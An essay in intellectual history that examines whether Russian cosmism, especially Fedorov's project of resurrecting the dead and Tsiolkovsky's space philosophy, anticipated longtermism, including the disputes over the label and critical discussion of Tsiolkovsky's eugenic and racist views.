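# Russian Cosmism and Soviet Futurism as Precursors of Longtermism

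## The Russian cosmists and longtermism in outline

Russian cosmism refers to the ideas of a loose group of Russian thinkers, most of them active between the 1860s and the 1930s, who believed that humanity's mission in the universe is to bring nature under rational control, overcome death and live beyond the Earth. Soviet futurism covers the programs and theories with which Soviet scientists and planners tried to build or forecast the future, and is distinct from the Futurist art of the 1910s. Longtermism, a much younger idea from English-speaking moral philosophy, is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.

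Russian cosmism and longtermism both include writers who have wanted people to settle other worlds and writers who have asked what the living owe to people who are not alive now. However, the cosmists' founder was thinking mainly of the dead, while longtermists think mainly of the unborn. Whether the cosmists were precursors of longtermism depends on what counts as a precursor and on whether "the cosmists" ever existed as a group, which historians dispute.

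| Who | Landmark | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), Moscow librarian | Disciples print his *Philosophy of the Common Task* after his death, in two volumes, the second in 1913 | He wanted all living people to work together to raise all the dead. |
| Konstantin Tsiolkovsky (1857–1935), schoolteacher and rocket theorist | Publishes the mathematics of reaching space by rocket, 1903 | He wanted humanity to settle space and perfect life there until no suffering remained. |
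| Alexander Bogdanov (1873–1928), revolutionary and scientist | Publishes the first part of *Tektology*, 1913; directs a blood transfusion institute from 1926 | He wanted one science of organization for all human activity, and hoped to reverse ageing with transfusions. |
| The Biocosmists, a circle of anarchist poets | Publish a manifesto in the newspaper *Izvestia*, 1922 | They wanted immortality and the freedom of the cosmos for every individual. |
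| Alexander Chizhevsky (1897–1964), scientist and poet | Publishes *Physical Factors of the Historical Process*, 1924 | He wanted to explain the upheavals of human history by the cycles of sunspots. |
| Vladimir Vernadsky (1863–1945), geochemist | Publishes *The Biosphere*, 1926 | He wanted human reason to take conscious charge of its growing power over the planet. |

Most of these dates come from a timeline that Anastasia Gacheva, Arseny Zhilyaev and Anton Vidokle compiled for e-flux Journal's *Editorial—Russian Cosmism* (2018), an art magazine's introduction to the subject. The table makes the six look more connected than they were. Some links are real. Chizhevsky met Tsiolkovsky in the town of Kaluga in 1914, while still a student, and later wrote the introduction to one of Tsiolkovsky's books on rocketry. But Fedorov published almost nothing in his lifetime, and his disciples printed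 only 480 copies of his first volume, in 1906 or 1907 (accounts differ), and gave them away to a small circle. The historian Asif Siddiqi, in a chapter of Betts and Smith's *Science, Religion and Communism in Cold War Europe* (2016), thinks Vernadsky probably never heard of Fedorov. Neither Fedorov nor Tsiolkovsky ever called himself a cosmist.

### The history of the label

Critics around 1920 wrote of "cosmism" in the poetry of the Revolution, which was full of stars and planets, but "Russian cosmism" became the name of a philosophical tradition only about fifty years later. Siddiqi traces what is probably its first appearance in print to a 1970 encyclopedia entry on Vernadsky by R. A. Galtseva. That same year Nikolai Gavriushin, a young philologist, gave a paper on Tsiolkovsky's philosophy at the annual Tsiolkovsky conference in Kaluga, and published it in 1972 as "From the History of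 Russian Cosmism".

Svetlana Semenova, a specialist in French literature who had worked on Camus and Sartre, did the most to spread the idea. According to *Semenova, Svetlana*, an entry in Filosofia, an online encyclopedia of Russian thought, she discovered Fedorov in 1972 and found in him an answer to the existentialists: if death makes life absurd, people should abolish death. She began publishing articles on him later in the decade. In 1982 she and the philosopher Arseny Gulyga brought out the first mass edition of his writings, and from 1987 until her death in 2014 she led a seminar on him in Moscow. The revival needed some political cover in Soviet conditions, and Mikhail Epstein's *Cosmism* (2021), also in Filosofia, describes how the early publications presented themselves as additions to Marxism, with Marx showing the way to a classless society and Fedorov explaining what to do after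 that. By the 1990s cosmism had a large literature and an ultranationalist wing, and writers were counting as cosmists almost any Russian who had ever connected humanity with the cosmos.

Semenova and others assembled the tradition decades after most of its supposed members had died. Michael Hagemeister, a German historian who published a pioneering Western study of Fedorov in 1989, comes close to calling it a fiction. *Russian cosmism in the interpretation of modern Western philosophy* (Tumarkina, 2020) quotes at length a 2018 interview in which he called cosmism a syncretic, hybrid ideology and said that its supposed members differ so much in aims, methods and worldview that they have practically nothing in common. He pointed to Pavel Florensky, an Orthodox priest and theologian, and Tsiolkovsky, a panpsychist (someone who believes that all matter has some capacity to feel) with leanings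 toward Buddhism. The interview's title included the phrase "invention of tradition", a historians' term for a lineage that people put together recently and present as old. In an article that appeared in Russian in 1998, Hagemeister had still written of a broad intellectual movement, though he thought its doctrine highly speculative and vague.

Siddiqi reached a similar view by checking the boldest claim made for the tradition, that Fedorov's ideas inspired the Soviet space program. A 2011 BBC documentary, for instance, credited Fedorov with setting Russians on course for Yuri Gagarin's flight. Siddiqi searched the writings of the people who built the rockets and found no sign of this influence. Valentin Glushko, who designed the engines that carried Gagarin, credited a popular book, Yakov Perelman's *Interplanetary Travels*. Hundreds of memoirs of the space program appeared in the 1990s,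 many of them harshly critical of Stalin and Marxism, and none contains a hint of mystical inspiration. This is good evidence against the claim, because by then censorship could no longer explain the omission.

Defenders of the label mostly base it on shared themes. In their 1993 anthology of cosmist writing, Semenova and her daughter Gacheva named "active evolution" as the common thread. This is the idea that humans, a product of evolution, can now steer it and should use reason and moral sense to transform both the world and their own unfinished nature. Gacheva's *Russkii kosmizm v ideyakh i litsakh* ("Russian Cosmism in Ideas and Faces", 2019) accordingly presents cosmism as an original current of Russian philosophy and science. An e-flux essay on cosmist aesthetics divides the cosmists into a scientific branch, which includes Vernadsky and Chizhevsky, and a religious branch, which includes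 Florensky and Fedorov's followers of the 1920s. It gives Tsiolkovsky a special place in what it calls a "family of ideas". According to the essay, all the cosmists regard humanity as a participant in the making of the world, whereas others had regarded it as a spectator.

The American scholar George Young, who wrote *The Russian Cosmists* (2012), defends the tradition on similar grounds. He values it for joining religious practice to advanced science and for its sense of how much time and space people inhabit. He is not a believer, and Tumarkina quotes his warning that the cosmists are contradictory, even mad, and fit only for mature audiences. Hagemeister nonetheless finds the book too fond of its subjects. Aleksandrov replies to Hagemeister in *The concept of Russian cosmism by Michael Hagemeister*, complaining that he never took the main figures one at a time and attacked only the blurred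 composite that took shape in the late 1980s. That complaint about method is fair, but Aleksandrov also grants that the leading cosmists had no common political program and often held opposite views, which is much of Hagemeister's point.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The sceptics seem right about the history, since most of these people did not work together or use the name, and several had not read one another. These thinkers do share the theme of active evolution, but it is too broad to show by itself that a Russian school existed. It describes the French Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin about as well as it describes Vernadsky, and Semenova wrote a book on Teilhard. "Cosmism" is still a useful word for a family of similar ideas, as long as nobody treats it as proof that one thinker got an idea from another.

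### Transhumanism, longtermism and macrostrategy

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing and death. The British biologist Julian Huxley popularized the word in a 1957 essay of that name, and in 1990 the philosopher Max More wrote a manifesto for the modern movement, "Transhumanism: Toward a Futurist Philosophy". The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. The e-flux Journal timeline lists *Daedalus* (1923), by the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane, as an early vision of transhumanist thought. The book appears there among the Biocosmists and Mayakovsky's verses on resurrection, but its entry gives no link between Haldane and any Russian.

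The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill and his colleagues coined the term "longtermism" around 2017, and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) brought the idea to a wide public. Its central thought is older. Near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Unlike most people, he saw a larger gap between the second and third than between the first and second, because extinction would also prevent every generation that might have followed.

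Ordinary longtermism makes the long-run future one key priority among others. Strong longtermism goes further. Its standard statement is "The Case for Strong Longtermism", which Hilary Greaves and MacAskill first circulated in 2019. They argue that in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future. They separately claim that people ought to choose such options. Suppose a donor must choose between malaria nets, which save lives this year, and research that might prevent a pandemic able to end civilization. An ordinary longtermist can see good reasons for both. A strong longtermist would decide largely by comparing their effects over the next thousands or millions of years.

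Macrostrategy is the study of how present choices affect civilization's long-run outcome. The term took hold in the 2010s at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which Bostrom founded in 2005 and the university closed in 2024. The field has no single founding text, but two of Bostrom's works come closest. "Existential Risks" (2002) drew attention to dangers that could kill everyone or permanently destroy most of humanity's potential. "Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy", a 2014 lecture, examined how a single overlooked argument can turn a sensible long-range plan into a harmful one. A macrostrategy researcher might ask, for example, whether speeding up a given technology makes a catastrophe more or less likely.

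### Three grades of precursor

Epstein writes that cosmism "resonates" with transhumanism. The word is too vague to dispute and could mean any of three more exact relations.

The weakest grade of connection is resemblance, where two people held similar ideas but nobody has shown a link. Fedorov and Vernadsky both wanted to bring natural forces under human direction, but no other connection between them is known. The next grade is a shared source, where both people drew on the same earlier book or doctrine. Two Russian readers of Helena Blavatsky, the founder of the occult movement called theosophy, could easily have come to describe the universe as conscious in similar ways without hearing of each other. The third is documented influence, where a letter, citation, diary or credible first-hand testimony shows that one person took an idea from the other. There is such evidence for the painter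 Vasily Chekrygin, who came across Fedorov's ideas around 1921 and planned a cathedral devoted to Fedorov's common task, with frescoes of the dead rising and moving out into space.

There may be evidence of influence for one of a thinker's beliefs and none for the others. This matters in the best-known case, the supposed friendship between Fedorov and Tsiolkovsky.

From 1873 to 1876, Tsiolkovsky was a poor teenager teaching himself science in Moscow, and he read in the Chertkov Library, where Fedorov worked. In his autobiography, published posthumously in 1939, he says he met a library employee who turned out to be the well-known ascetic Fedorov. Later authors claimed more than this. A 1971 newspaper article by the writer Viktor Shklovsky probably started the legend that Fedorov pointed the boy toward space travel. The e-flux Journal editorial calls Tsiolkovsky Fedorov's "library pupil",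 and Filosofia says he described himself as a disciple.

Siddiqi read the pencil manuscript of Tsiolkovsky's autobiography, written in 1934 and 1935, in the Academy of Sciences archive. Where the printed text has "met", the manuscript has "noticed". Tsiolkovsky had seen Fedorov, perhaps once, and the wording strongly implies that the two never spoke. Siddiqi found no other mention of Fedorov in Tsiolkovsky's writings, public or private. The timeline does print a much warmer quotation, in which Tsiolkovsky says that Fedorov took the place of university professors for him, but it gives no source. Fear of the authorities is a possible but not very convincing explanation for the silence. The police arrested two of Fedorov's leading followers in 1929, yet Tsiolkovsky praised Fedorov by name in his autobiography a few years later.

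The other testimony points the same way. Boris Vorobyov, an early biographer who knew Tsiolkovsky well, reported in 1940 that, according to the family, Tsiolkovsky learned of Fedorov's philosophy as an adult, from magazine articles. In the 1960s the journalist Konstantin Altaisky recalled Tsiolkovsky saying that he heard of these ideas about ten years after *The Philosophy of the Common Task* came out. Altaisky is a shaky witness, since he had also published an account of Fedorov's influence on the young Tsiolkovsky. But if this recollection is accurate, Tsiolkovsky heard of the ideas in about 1916, counting from the first volume, or 1923, counting from the second, and he had already published his rocket mathematics in 1903.

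There is no documented evidence that Tsiolkovsky took the idea of spaceflight from Fedorov, and in 1911 he credited it to the novelist Jules Verne. For his philosophical pamphlets, most of which he wrote after 1914, the question remains open. Siddiqi thinks it more than likely that Tsiolkovsky knew of Fedorov's book by then, but that does not document that the book influenced him. Their ideas are clearly similar, since both men wanted to master nature, leave the Earth and be rid of death. There is also a decent case that they drew on a shared source, because both mixed Christian belief with the late nineteenth century's confidence in science. But they disagreed about death. Fedorov wanted to reassemble the dead particle by particle, while Tsiolkovsky saw no need to, since he believed that atoms go on living after the body falls apart and that death is an illusion.

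## Fedorov's duty to raise the dead

Fedorov thought that death was a wrong and that the living had a duty to put it right by raising the dead. He called this work the common task. He meant a literal resurrection. Out of love for their parents, the living would one day use science to restore the body of every person who had ever lived.

Fedorov was the illegitimate son of a prince, Pavel Gagarin. He taught history and geography in small towns before he became a librarian in 1869, and he gave away most of his salary. After Fedorov's death, his disciple Vladimir Kozhevnikov found a note that he took for one of Fedorov's childhood memories. It describes the black bread that peasants ate in a famine year, and a child's horror on learning that people shoot each other in war. In *N. F. Fedorov's Place in Russian Intellectual History*, Medzibrodszky (2014) finds most of Fedorov's later subjects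 already in this note.

In 1864 a young socialist, Nikolai Peterson, went to see Fedorov, hoping to gain an ally for the revolution. New Lines Magazine's *The Russian Ascetic Who Reached for Immortality* includes parts of Peterson's account of the meeting. Fedorov told him that the French Revolution had its slogan backwards, because brotherhood could lead to freedom, but neither the freedom to follow one's whims nor an envious wish for equality would ever lead to brotherhood. He then laid out a plan for universal resurrection, and Peterson became a lifelong disciple.

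### The argument for the common task

Fedorov wrote a great deal and never set his case out in order. English readers know it mainly from Fedorov (1990), *What Was Man Created For?*, a selection from *The Philosophy of the Common Task* that Elisabeth Koutaissoff and Marilyn Minto translated. In outline, the argument goes like this:

1. Death is an evil, and it has natural causes.
2. The living owe their lives to the dead.
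3. People must repay a debt if they are able to.
4. Science can in time control the natural forces that kill people and scatter their remains.
5. So all the living must join in raising all the dead.

Chepurin and Dubilet (2023), in *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons*, connect Fedorov's thinking with the droughts and famines of 1876–1880 and 1889–1891, and quote his remark that hunger and death have the same causes. He saw nature as a blind force that kills because nobody directs it. On this view, death is rather like a crop failure, with physical causes that people might learn to remove. He complained that even philosophers who doubt everything else accept death as inevitable, although nobody had properly studied it. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Fëdorov, Nikolai Fëdorovich (1829–1903)*, he held that we die because we neglect a God-given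 duty to regulate nature.

Fedorov thought the living are indebted to the dead partly out of gratitude. In passages from the English translation in *Non-Mormons on Transfiguration and Resurrection*, a collection on a Mormon transhumanist website, he writes that each person is "a son of all the deceased fathers" and has a duty to them. He also thought the living should feel guilt, because children use up their parents' strength and then take their place, and because the living eat food that grows in soil made from the dead. Dobieszewski (2012), in *Nikolai Fyodorov*, reports Fedorov's view that humanity gave up open cannibalism long ago but still practises it covertly.

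From this, Fedorov concluded that the commandment "do not kill" is an order to raise the dead, since merely refraining from killing leaves people to die. He also held that the living cannot have immortality unless they raise everyone else, which sets him apart from most people who have since experimented with extending life.

Orthodox Christians already expected God to raise the dead. Fedorov thought people should do it, and he saw Christ's raising of Lazarus as a model for them to copy. Russian has one word, *voskresenie*, for rising from the dead and another, *voskreshenie*, for raising someone else, and Fedorov built his doctrine on the second. In the fourth part of *The Question of Brotherhood*, his main treatise, he argued that turning the dogma of resurrection into a duty of children would unite believers and doubters in one task and end their disputes.

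### From rainmaking to other worlds

Fedorov called the practical side of his plan the regulation of nature, meaning human control of the weather, then of the Earth and finally of the cosmos. His plan started with the army. In 1891, a year of famine in Russia, experimenters there and abroad were trying to cause rain with explosives, and Fedorov saw a new occupation for soldiers. He complained that the military studied every new discovery for its use in war, and argued that it could use its equipment and discipline against droughts, floods and hurricanes instead. Meteorologists have since abandoned the idea that explosions cause rain. Soviet engineers would later try far larger schemes to control rivers and climate.

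Fedorov wanted to go on to manage the whole atmosphere, using the winds to ventilate the planet and the rains to irrigate it. Power from the sun would free miners from underground labour, which he compared to a convict's. These measures would help living people even if nobody were ever resurrected, so the early part of the plan is much easier to accept than the rest.

Fedorov wanted to bring cemeteries back to the centre of settlements and put schools, museums and observatories beside them. Everyone, including peasants, would become a researcher. He disliked the separation of scholars from the people, and thought science would go on producing trifles for factories until the poor took part in it.

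The researchers would collect the scattered particles of each dead body and return them to the creature they first belonged to. Some later readers find a second, hereditary method in Fedorov's writings. Each generation would restore its parents from what it had inherited from them, and the parents would then restore theirs, all the way back.

Fedorov also wanted people to control the Earth's motion. He treated this and the search for "new lands" as parts of the same problem as the weather, which was how to make people secure against hunger. The resurrected would need room as well. The Population Reference Bureau estimates that about 117 billion people have been born, which means more than a dozen dead for each living person. Fedorov believed that other worlds had no rational inhabitants, and in a passage quoted in the e-flux essay on cosmist aesthetics, he assigns those worlds to the resurrected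 generations to govern. He saw space travel mainly as a consequence of the duty to the dead.

Fedorov expected that people would resurrect their parents instead of having children. He was celibate and thought sexual energy should go into this work. Once it was complete, humanity would therefore consist of everyone who had ever lived, with few or no new people.

### The case against progress

Many of Fedorov's contemporaries took comfort in the thought that later generations would live better, but Fedorov thought this made the miseries of history worse. Chepurin and Dubilet quote him as calling progress "generational egoism", because it makes sons the judges of their fathers.

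Fedorov reasoned that if the happiness of later people justifies the suffering of earlier ones, then the earlier people have served as mere means. The later people cannot keep what they gain, because they grow old and the next generation displaces them in turn. Progress therefore uses up every generation, however long it continues. "Progress is true hell," he wrote, and the human task was to lead its victims out. He also thought that believers in progress had borrowed the idea from evolution, in which species change while individuals die. In his view, people who imitate that process become tools of a blind force just when they could begin to direct it.

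This is why Fedorov's duty is to past generations. A golden age in the year 3000 would do nothing for a peasant who starved in 1891, and only the peasant's own return could make up the loss. People who are not yet born have lost nothing, so duties to them play little part in his argument. He similarly criticized the socialists for wanting to share wealth among the living while forgetting the dead. He agreed with them that the division into rich and poor was a source of evil, but he thought poverty would last as long as death did.

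The argument is strongest for the dead whom others exploited, such as the peasants who died building St Petersburg. It is much weaker for parents who died old, wanting their children to have a better life than theirs, because they would not think their children had wronged them by having one. Fedorov needs the charge to hold for everyone, so he treats every new generation as evicting the one before it.

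### Debts to people who no longer exist

Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because when it comes we no longer exist. One of his followers might add that nobody can owe anything to a person who does not exist. Most people do not live by this, since they keep promises to the dying and think it wrong to ignore a will. But Fedorov has a reply that other defenders of duties to the dead lack. If the raising succeeds, the people owed the duty will exist again. The dead would then resemble coma patients, who cannot benefit from anything now but will wake if their treatment succeeds. This is a good reply, but it depends entirely on whether anyone can raise the dead.

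It is harder to show that parents have lent their children anything. In "What Do Grown Children Owe Their Parents?" (1979), the philosopher Jane English argued that a favour nobody requested creates no debt, and that parents' sacrifices are such favours. In her view, any duties grown children have to their parents come from love or friendship, not from a debt. Fedorov could accept much of this, because he wrote that only love makes a duty welcome. But people mostly love those they have known, and Fedorov wanted them to help raise strangers who had died thousands of years earlier.

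Fedorov answered that all the dead are everyone's parents. As a claim about ancestry, this is closer to the truth than it sounds, because anyone who lived enough thousands of years ago and has living descendants is an ancestor of practically everyone alive. But people who died childless, including the many who died as infants, are nobody's ancestors. Fedorov included them because he regarded humanity as a single family. That is an attractive moral belief, but it does not follow from any debt for the gift of life.

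### Whether the same people would return

Fedorov wrote of returning particles to their original owners, but atoms pass from one body to another through soil and food. Early Christian writers worried about the same problem when they asked what would happen at the resurrection to flesh that a cannibal had eaten. Augustine held that it belonged to the person who had it first, and Fedorov's wording suggests the same rule. But a living body also replaces most of its atoms over the years, so it is unclear which ones Fedorov would have to collect.

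Even recovering all of a dead person's atoms might not be enough to bring that person back. In "The Possibility of Resurrection" (1978), the philosopher Peter van Inwagen imagines monks who claim to own a manuscript in Augustine's hand. They admit that it burned centuries ago but say that God remade it. Van Inwagen argues that the new manuscript could match the old one in every detail without being the one Augustine wrote. The same doubt applies to a great-grandmother whom scientists reassemble from recovered atoms.

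Fedorov told materialists that if the organism is only a machine, they should reassemble it and consciousness would return. This argument works against anyone who thinks a person is only an arrangement of matter. On that view, any atoms in the right arrangement would do, so researchers wouldn't need the original particles, only a record of their arrangement. Fedorov speculated that images of the dead might survive as a kind of radiation. Nobody knows how to recover a mind from traces in soil and air, and in most cases the traces have probably gone.

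Fedorov also planned to improve the people he raised. They would build their own organs and would not need to live at the expense of other creatures. Such a person might be better off, but a starved ploughman would have to change a great deal to become one, and each change makes it less certain that the person raised is still the ploughman.

Fedorov's argument is weakest in assuming that the dead can be restored as themselves. If they can't be, nobody can repay the debt, and by Fedorov's own principle there is no duty to raise them. The argument still supports a more modest duty to find out whether it can be done.

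### Solovyov's and Berdyaev's objections

Vladimir Solovyov, the leading Russian religious philosopher of the time, spent a night in the early 1880s reading Fedorov's manuscript. He wrote to Fedorov that he accepted the project unconditionally and regarded him as his teacher and spiritual father. *Le Sens de l'amour et le dialogue*, a study of their exchange, reports that both men also rejected any idea of progress that accepted other people's deaths for the sake of future prosperity.

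Solovyov soon expressed reservations in another letter. He wrote that physical resurrection could not be a goal in itself, because bringing people back while they still wanted to devour one another would be impossible and quite undesirable. Humanity had to return in the condition it ought to be in. He also thought the work had to be religious, whereas Fedorov relied on science.

Fedorov had already accepted much of the point about morals. He wrote that personal perfection is possible only within general perfection, and he expected the living to give up their quarrels as they worked together, before the first ancestor returned. But the people they raised would not have gone through this change. Fedorov wanted history to be "a resurrection and not a court of judgment", so he would not choose which of the dead deserved to return, and the tyrants would come back with their victims. He could reply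 that people are cruel because they are hungry and mortal, and that the raised would be neither.

Nikolai Berdyaev, a philosopher of the next generation, greatly admired Fedorov but rejected this explanation. *Russian thought lecture 9 Nikolai Fedorov and the utopia of the resurrected* (Sarah Young, 2013) cites Berdyaev's praise of Fedorov as a man who sought salvation for all and held each person responsible for everyone. In a 1915 essay on Fedorov's book, Berdyaev objected that Fedorov traced evil to blind nature and ignorance and had little sense of the evil that people choose freely, which better weather and longer lives would not cure.

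Fedorov's defenders can point out that he valued freedom. The e-flux essay quotes his view that only a being who has created itself can be free, which makes a body that is born and dies a kind of bondage. He also blamed evil on social arrangements as well as nature. Still, a self-made immortal could choose to be cruel, and Fedorov gives no good reason to think that none would. Berdyaev seems to me to have the better argument.

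Other religious critics asked whether Fedorov's teaching left God anything to do. Medzibrodszky reconstructs two debates from the years before 1917, in which Peterson defended the teaching against Prince Evgenii Trubetskoy and the young theologian S. A. Golovanenko. Golovanenko objected that it had no place for the transcendent. Probably the best answer is Dobieszewski's, that in Fedorov's scheme God raises the dead through human beings.

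### Room for refusal

Fedorov wrote that taking part in the common task "is the duty of all, without exception". Even people who could not work would receive more than support, because part of the task was to give them the abilities they lacked. The political theorist Sergei Prozorov has placed him, at least in part, among the precursors of Stalinism.

Everyone can have a duty that nobody enforces, such as the duty to visit a sick parent. Fedorov seems to have wanted the duty to raise the dead to work in a similar way. He refused to call a society adult if it needed "surveillance, coercion, and punishment", and he expected kinship to make force unnecessary. Chepurin and Dubilet, who reply to Prozorov at length, argue that the common task removes the division between those who govern and those who are governed.

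That may describe the community once everyone has joined it, but Fedorov looked to an Orthodox autocrat to bring it about. New Lines Magazine quotes his claim that "autocracy is the common task" and his dismissal of constitutions as a way of clinging to immaturity. If the work fails unless all join, a person who stays at home is keeping billions in their graves, and a ruler who believed this would find it hard to leave that person alone. I do not think Fedorov intended a tyranny, but he provided a justification for one and no safeguards against it.

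The dead have even less say. Doctors who revive an unconscious patient assume that the patient would agree, and the patient can later refuse further treatment. In Fedorov's world, someone who had been glad to die would wake among people who had abolished death and regarded immortality as the condition of being fully adult. Fedorov does not explain how such a person could decline.

### A book with few readers

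Very few people could have weighed these ideas in Fedorov's lifetime, when they circulated in conversation and manuscripts. Peterson sent one manuscript to Dostoevsky, who replied that he had read the ideas as if they were his own. Tolstoy admired Fedorov but never accepted the doctrine. The 480 copies of the first volume came out in Verny (now Almaty, Kazakhstan), far from the literary capitals, and the second volume followed in Moscow. Under Stalin, Fedorov's name disappeared from print in Russia, though a few followers kept his ideas alive, among them Nikolai Setnitsky in Harbin, China.

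Hagemeister (1989) recalls in *Nikolaj Fedorov* that when he began his research, Fedorov was mostly a name in footnotes. A 591-page German survey of Russian thought, published in 1979, mentioned him once, in a list. The same year, an anthology gave Soviet readers a few pages of extracts from his work. Yet writers who knew only a few of his slogans credited him with enormous influence.

The 1982 selection, with a stated print run of 50,000, was supposed to change this. Some copies had already gone out when senior officials declared the publication a mistake. They seized every copy they could find and put them in the closed sections of libraries. The editors received reprimands, and the publisher dropped a planned three-volume edition of Solovyov. By 1989, however, Hagemeister could describe Fedorov as one of the most quoted and discussed Russian thinkers in the Soviet Union.

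## Tsiolkovsky's universe without suffering

Tsiolkovsky saw no need for Fedorov's plan to resurrect the dead, since he thought their atoms go on to live in other bodies. He cared what those later lives would be like and concluded that intelligent beings should make sure none of them were miserable.

### The rocket and the reasons for it

Tsiolkovsky was nearly deaf, and he paid for his own research and printing. In 1903 he published a calculation of the speed that a rocket can reach in empty space, away from gravity:

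v = u × ln(M₀ ÷ M₁)

Here u is the speed at which gas leaves the engine, M₀ is the mass of the rocket with all its fuel, M₁ is its mass once the fuel has gone, and ln is the natural logarithm. A craft in low orbit has to travel at about 8 kilometres a second. Tsiolkovsky proposed burning liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, which in modern engines produces gas speeds of up to 4.5 kilometres a second. At that gas speed, the rocket must weigh about six times as much full as empty. At half that speed, it must weigh 35 times as much. Gravity and air resistance make the real ratios higher, but the calculation showed that a rocket with the right fuel could reach space. Siddiqi regards the paper and its supplements of 1911 to 1914 as the first coherent mathematical treatment of spaceflight anywhere.

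None of this explains why anyone should go. Mikhail Tikhonravov, one of the architects of the Soviet space program, dealt with this question in a footnote to his 1970 lecture on Tsiolkovsky and the future. The footnote referred readers to unpublished manuscripts, but Tsiolkovsky had published many of his reasons himself, in small booklets. Siddiqi gives a total of 68 philosophical works that Tsiolkovsky published, and his philosophical writings are much longer than everything he wrote on aircraft and rockets.

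One reason was energy. In 1929 Tsiolkovsky wrote that the solar system would provide two billion times as much as the Earth does. He was about right, since the Earth catches roughly one part in two billion of the Sun's light. Another reason was room. In *Creatures higher than a Man*, he expected settlers to build dwellings in the space around the Sun and multiply until they outnumbered the Earth's inhabitants a billionfold.

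He also wanted humanity to survive. Hagemeister's *Konstantin Tsiolkovskii and the Occult Roots of Soviet Space Travel* (2012) lists overpopulation, an asteroid impact, an explosion in the Earth's core and the death of the Sun among the dangers Tsiolkovsky had in mind. Moving to another star would only postpone the problem, because that star would die too. In his essay *Living Beings in the Cosmos* (c. 1929), Tsiolkovsky therefore imagined unions of neighbouring solar systems whose leaders would find an empty place for each population before its sun died.

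The last reason was to improve the human body. Tsiolkovsky thought gravity kept brains small, and he estimated that if gravity fell by half, an animal of the same shape could be twice as tall and have a brain eight times as big. He wanted lungs with a separate exit, so that air would flow straight through them, and he expected people to remake themselves by exercise, selective breeding and surgery. He also described a creature, sealed inside its own skin, that would make its food and oxygen from sunlight and live in open space. Sunlight falling on a human body, converted at the efficiency of ordinary plants, would supply less than a quarter of the energy the body uses at rest, so such a creature would need something like leaves.

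Some accounts of Tsiolkovsky's ideas go further, with humanity ultimately turning into radiation. The main source is Chizhevsky's record of their conversations, which exists in two substantially different versions, so it is weaker evidence than Tsiolkovsky's own essays.

### The interests of an atom

Tsiolkovsky's fullest published statement of his ethics is *Monism of the Universe* (1925), which he had printed in Kaluga in an edition of 2,000 copies. Monism here means that all matter is of one kind and obeys the same laws. He took much of this view, and his panpsychism, from the German scientists Ernst Haeckel and Gustav Fechner. In May 1935, four months before his death, he restated his views in *The Cosmic Philosophy*, which first appeared in print in 1981.

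In *Theorems of Life*, an addendum to *Monism* that he wrote between 1928 and 1930, Tsiolkovsky lists things in order of complexity, from humans through fish, insects and bacteria down to minerals and single atoms. He could find no point on the list where feeling begins, so he concluded that all matter feels to some degree. He thought an atom in a stone feels almost nothing. In *Citizens of the Universe* (1933) he wrote that its feeling has only "mathematical value", like the weight of a speck of dust that nobody bothers to weigh. But he believed that an atom in an animal's brain feels what the animal feels. He compared the atom to a gramophone record, which is silent until something makes it play.

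He then argued that every atom will live many times, because matter in the universe keeps mixing and time has no end. The atoms of our bodies were once part of the Sun, yet they became part of living things.

The waits between these lives may last billions of years, but Tsiolkovsky argued that they do not count, because an atom in a rock has no sense of time. In his essay "New Ethics", he wrote that the atom cannot perceive the gaps of non-being. For the atom, one life follows directly on another, roughly as waking from a general anaesthetic seems to follow directly on losing consciousness.

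This consoling idea becomes disturbing if some life is miserable. If a tenth of all living matter is miserable, then over a long enough time each atom will spend about a tenth of its felt existence in misery. The ages between lives won't reduce that share, because the atom feels nothing during them. Anyone who cares about the future of their own atoms should therefore want misery to disappear everywhere, including on planets they will never see. Tsiolkovsky thought of this as selfishness, properly understood, and the title of a booklet he published in 1928 means roughly "Love for Oneself, or True Self-Love".

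Siddiqi thinks these beliefs largely explain why Tsiolkovsky showed so little sorrow when several of his children died young, two of them by suicide. The poet Nikolai Zabolotsky read the booklets avidly, but he wrote to Tsiolkovsky in 1932 objecting that the immortality of matter would not satisfy anyone who wanted to be immortal as an individual.

### Removing imperfect life

Tsiolkovsky thought that beings on other planets had already acted on this reasoning. He estimated that at least a million billion billion planets had life as advanced as the Earth's. Many were much older, and their inhabitants could travel between worlds as easily as people took trains. In *The Cosmic Philosophy* they visit young planets where animals are still killing one another, destroy this primitive life "as much as possible without suffering", and replace it with their own perfect breed. He argued that this was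 not cruel, because otherwise the agony would have gone on for millions of years.

Tsiolkovsky wanted humans to do something similar. According to Hagemeister, the life he wanted them to eliminate included all animals, most plants, and humans with physical or moral defects, and he compared this to a gardener's weeding. In *Citizens of the Universe*, he proposed a gentler method than the aliens'. He wrote that "reproduction of the imperfect should be stopped", without cruelty, and that there were many ways to do it. Meanwhile, higher beings should help everything perfect to multiply as fast as possible. He also found sexual reproduction humiliating and hoped that artificial fertilization or virgin birth would replace it.

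In Tsiolkovsky's universe, the best people would govern. Each planet would elect a council and a president, who would be its most perfect inhabitant. Solar systems, groups of suns and galaxies would also choose presidents, each more perfect than those at the level below. He thought wars happened because many wills ruled humankind instead of one. Ordinary citizens would vote, starting in something like a village council, but he wrote little about how they could remove a flawed president.

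### "Lowest races" and the eugenics of the time

Tsiolkovsky also applied the argument to races. In an essay he finished in 1918, which Siddiqi quotes, he wrote that he did not want to live the life of "a negro or an Indian". He went on to claim that the good of any atom, even one in a Papuan, "requires the extinction also of the lowest races of humanity", and of the most imperfect individuals in every race.

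This follows the same pattern as the rest of his ethics. He reasoned that any atom might one day belong to one of these people, so for the atom's sake there should be none of them. He assumed that their lives were bad and that race was the reason. Much of the hardship that such peoples suffered in 1918 came from conquest and colonial rule, and the obvious remedy was to stop oppressing them.

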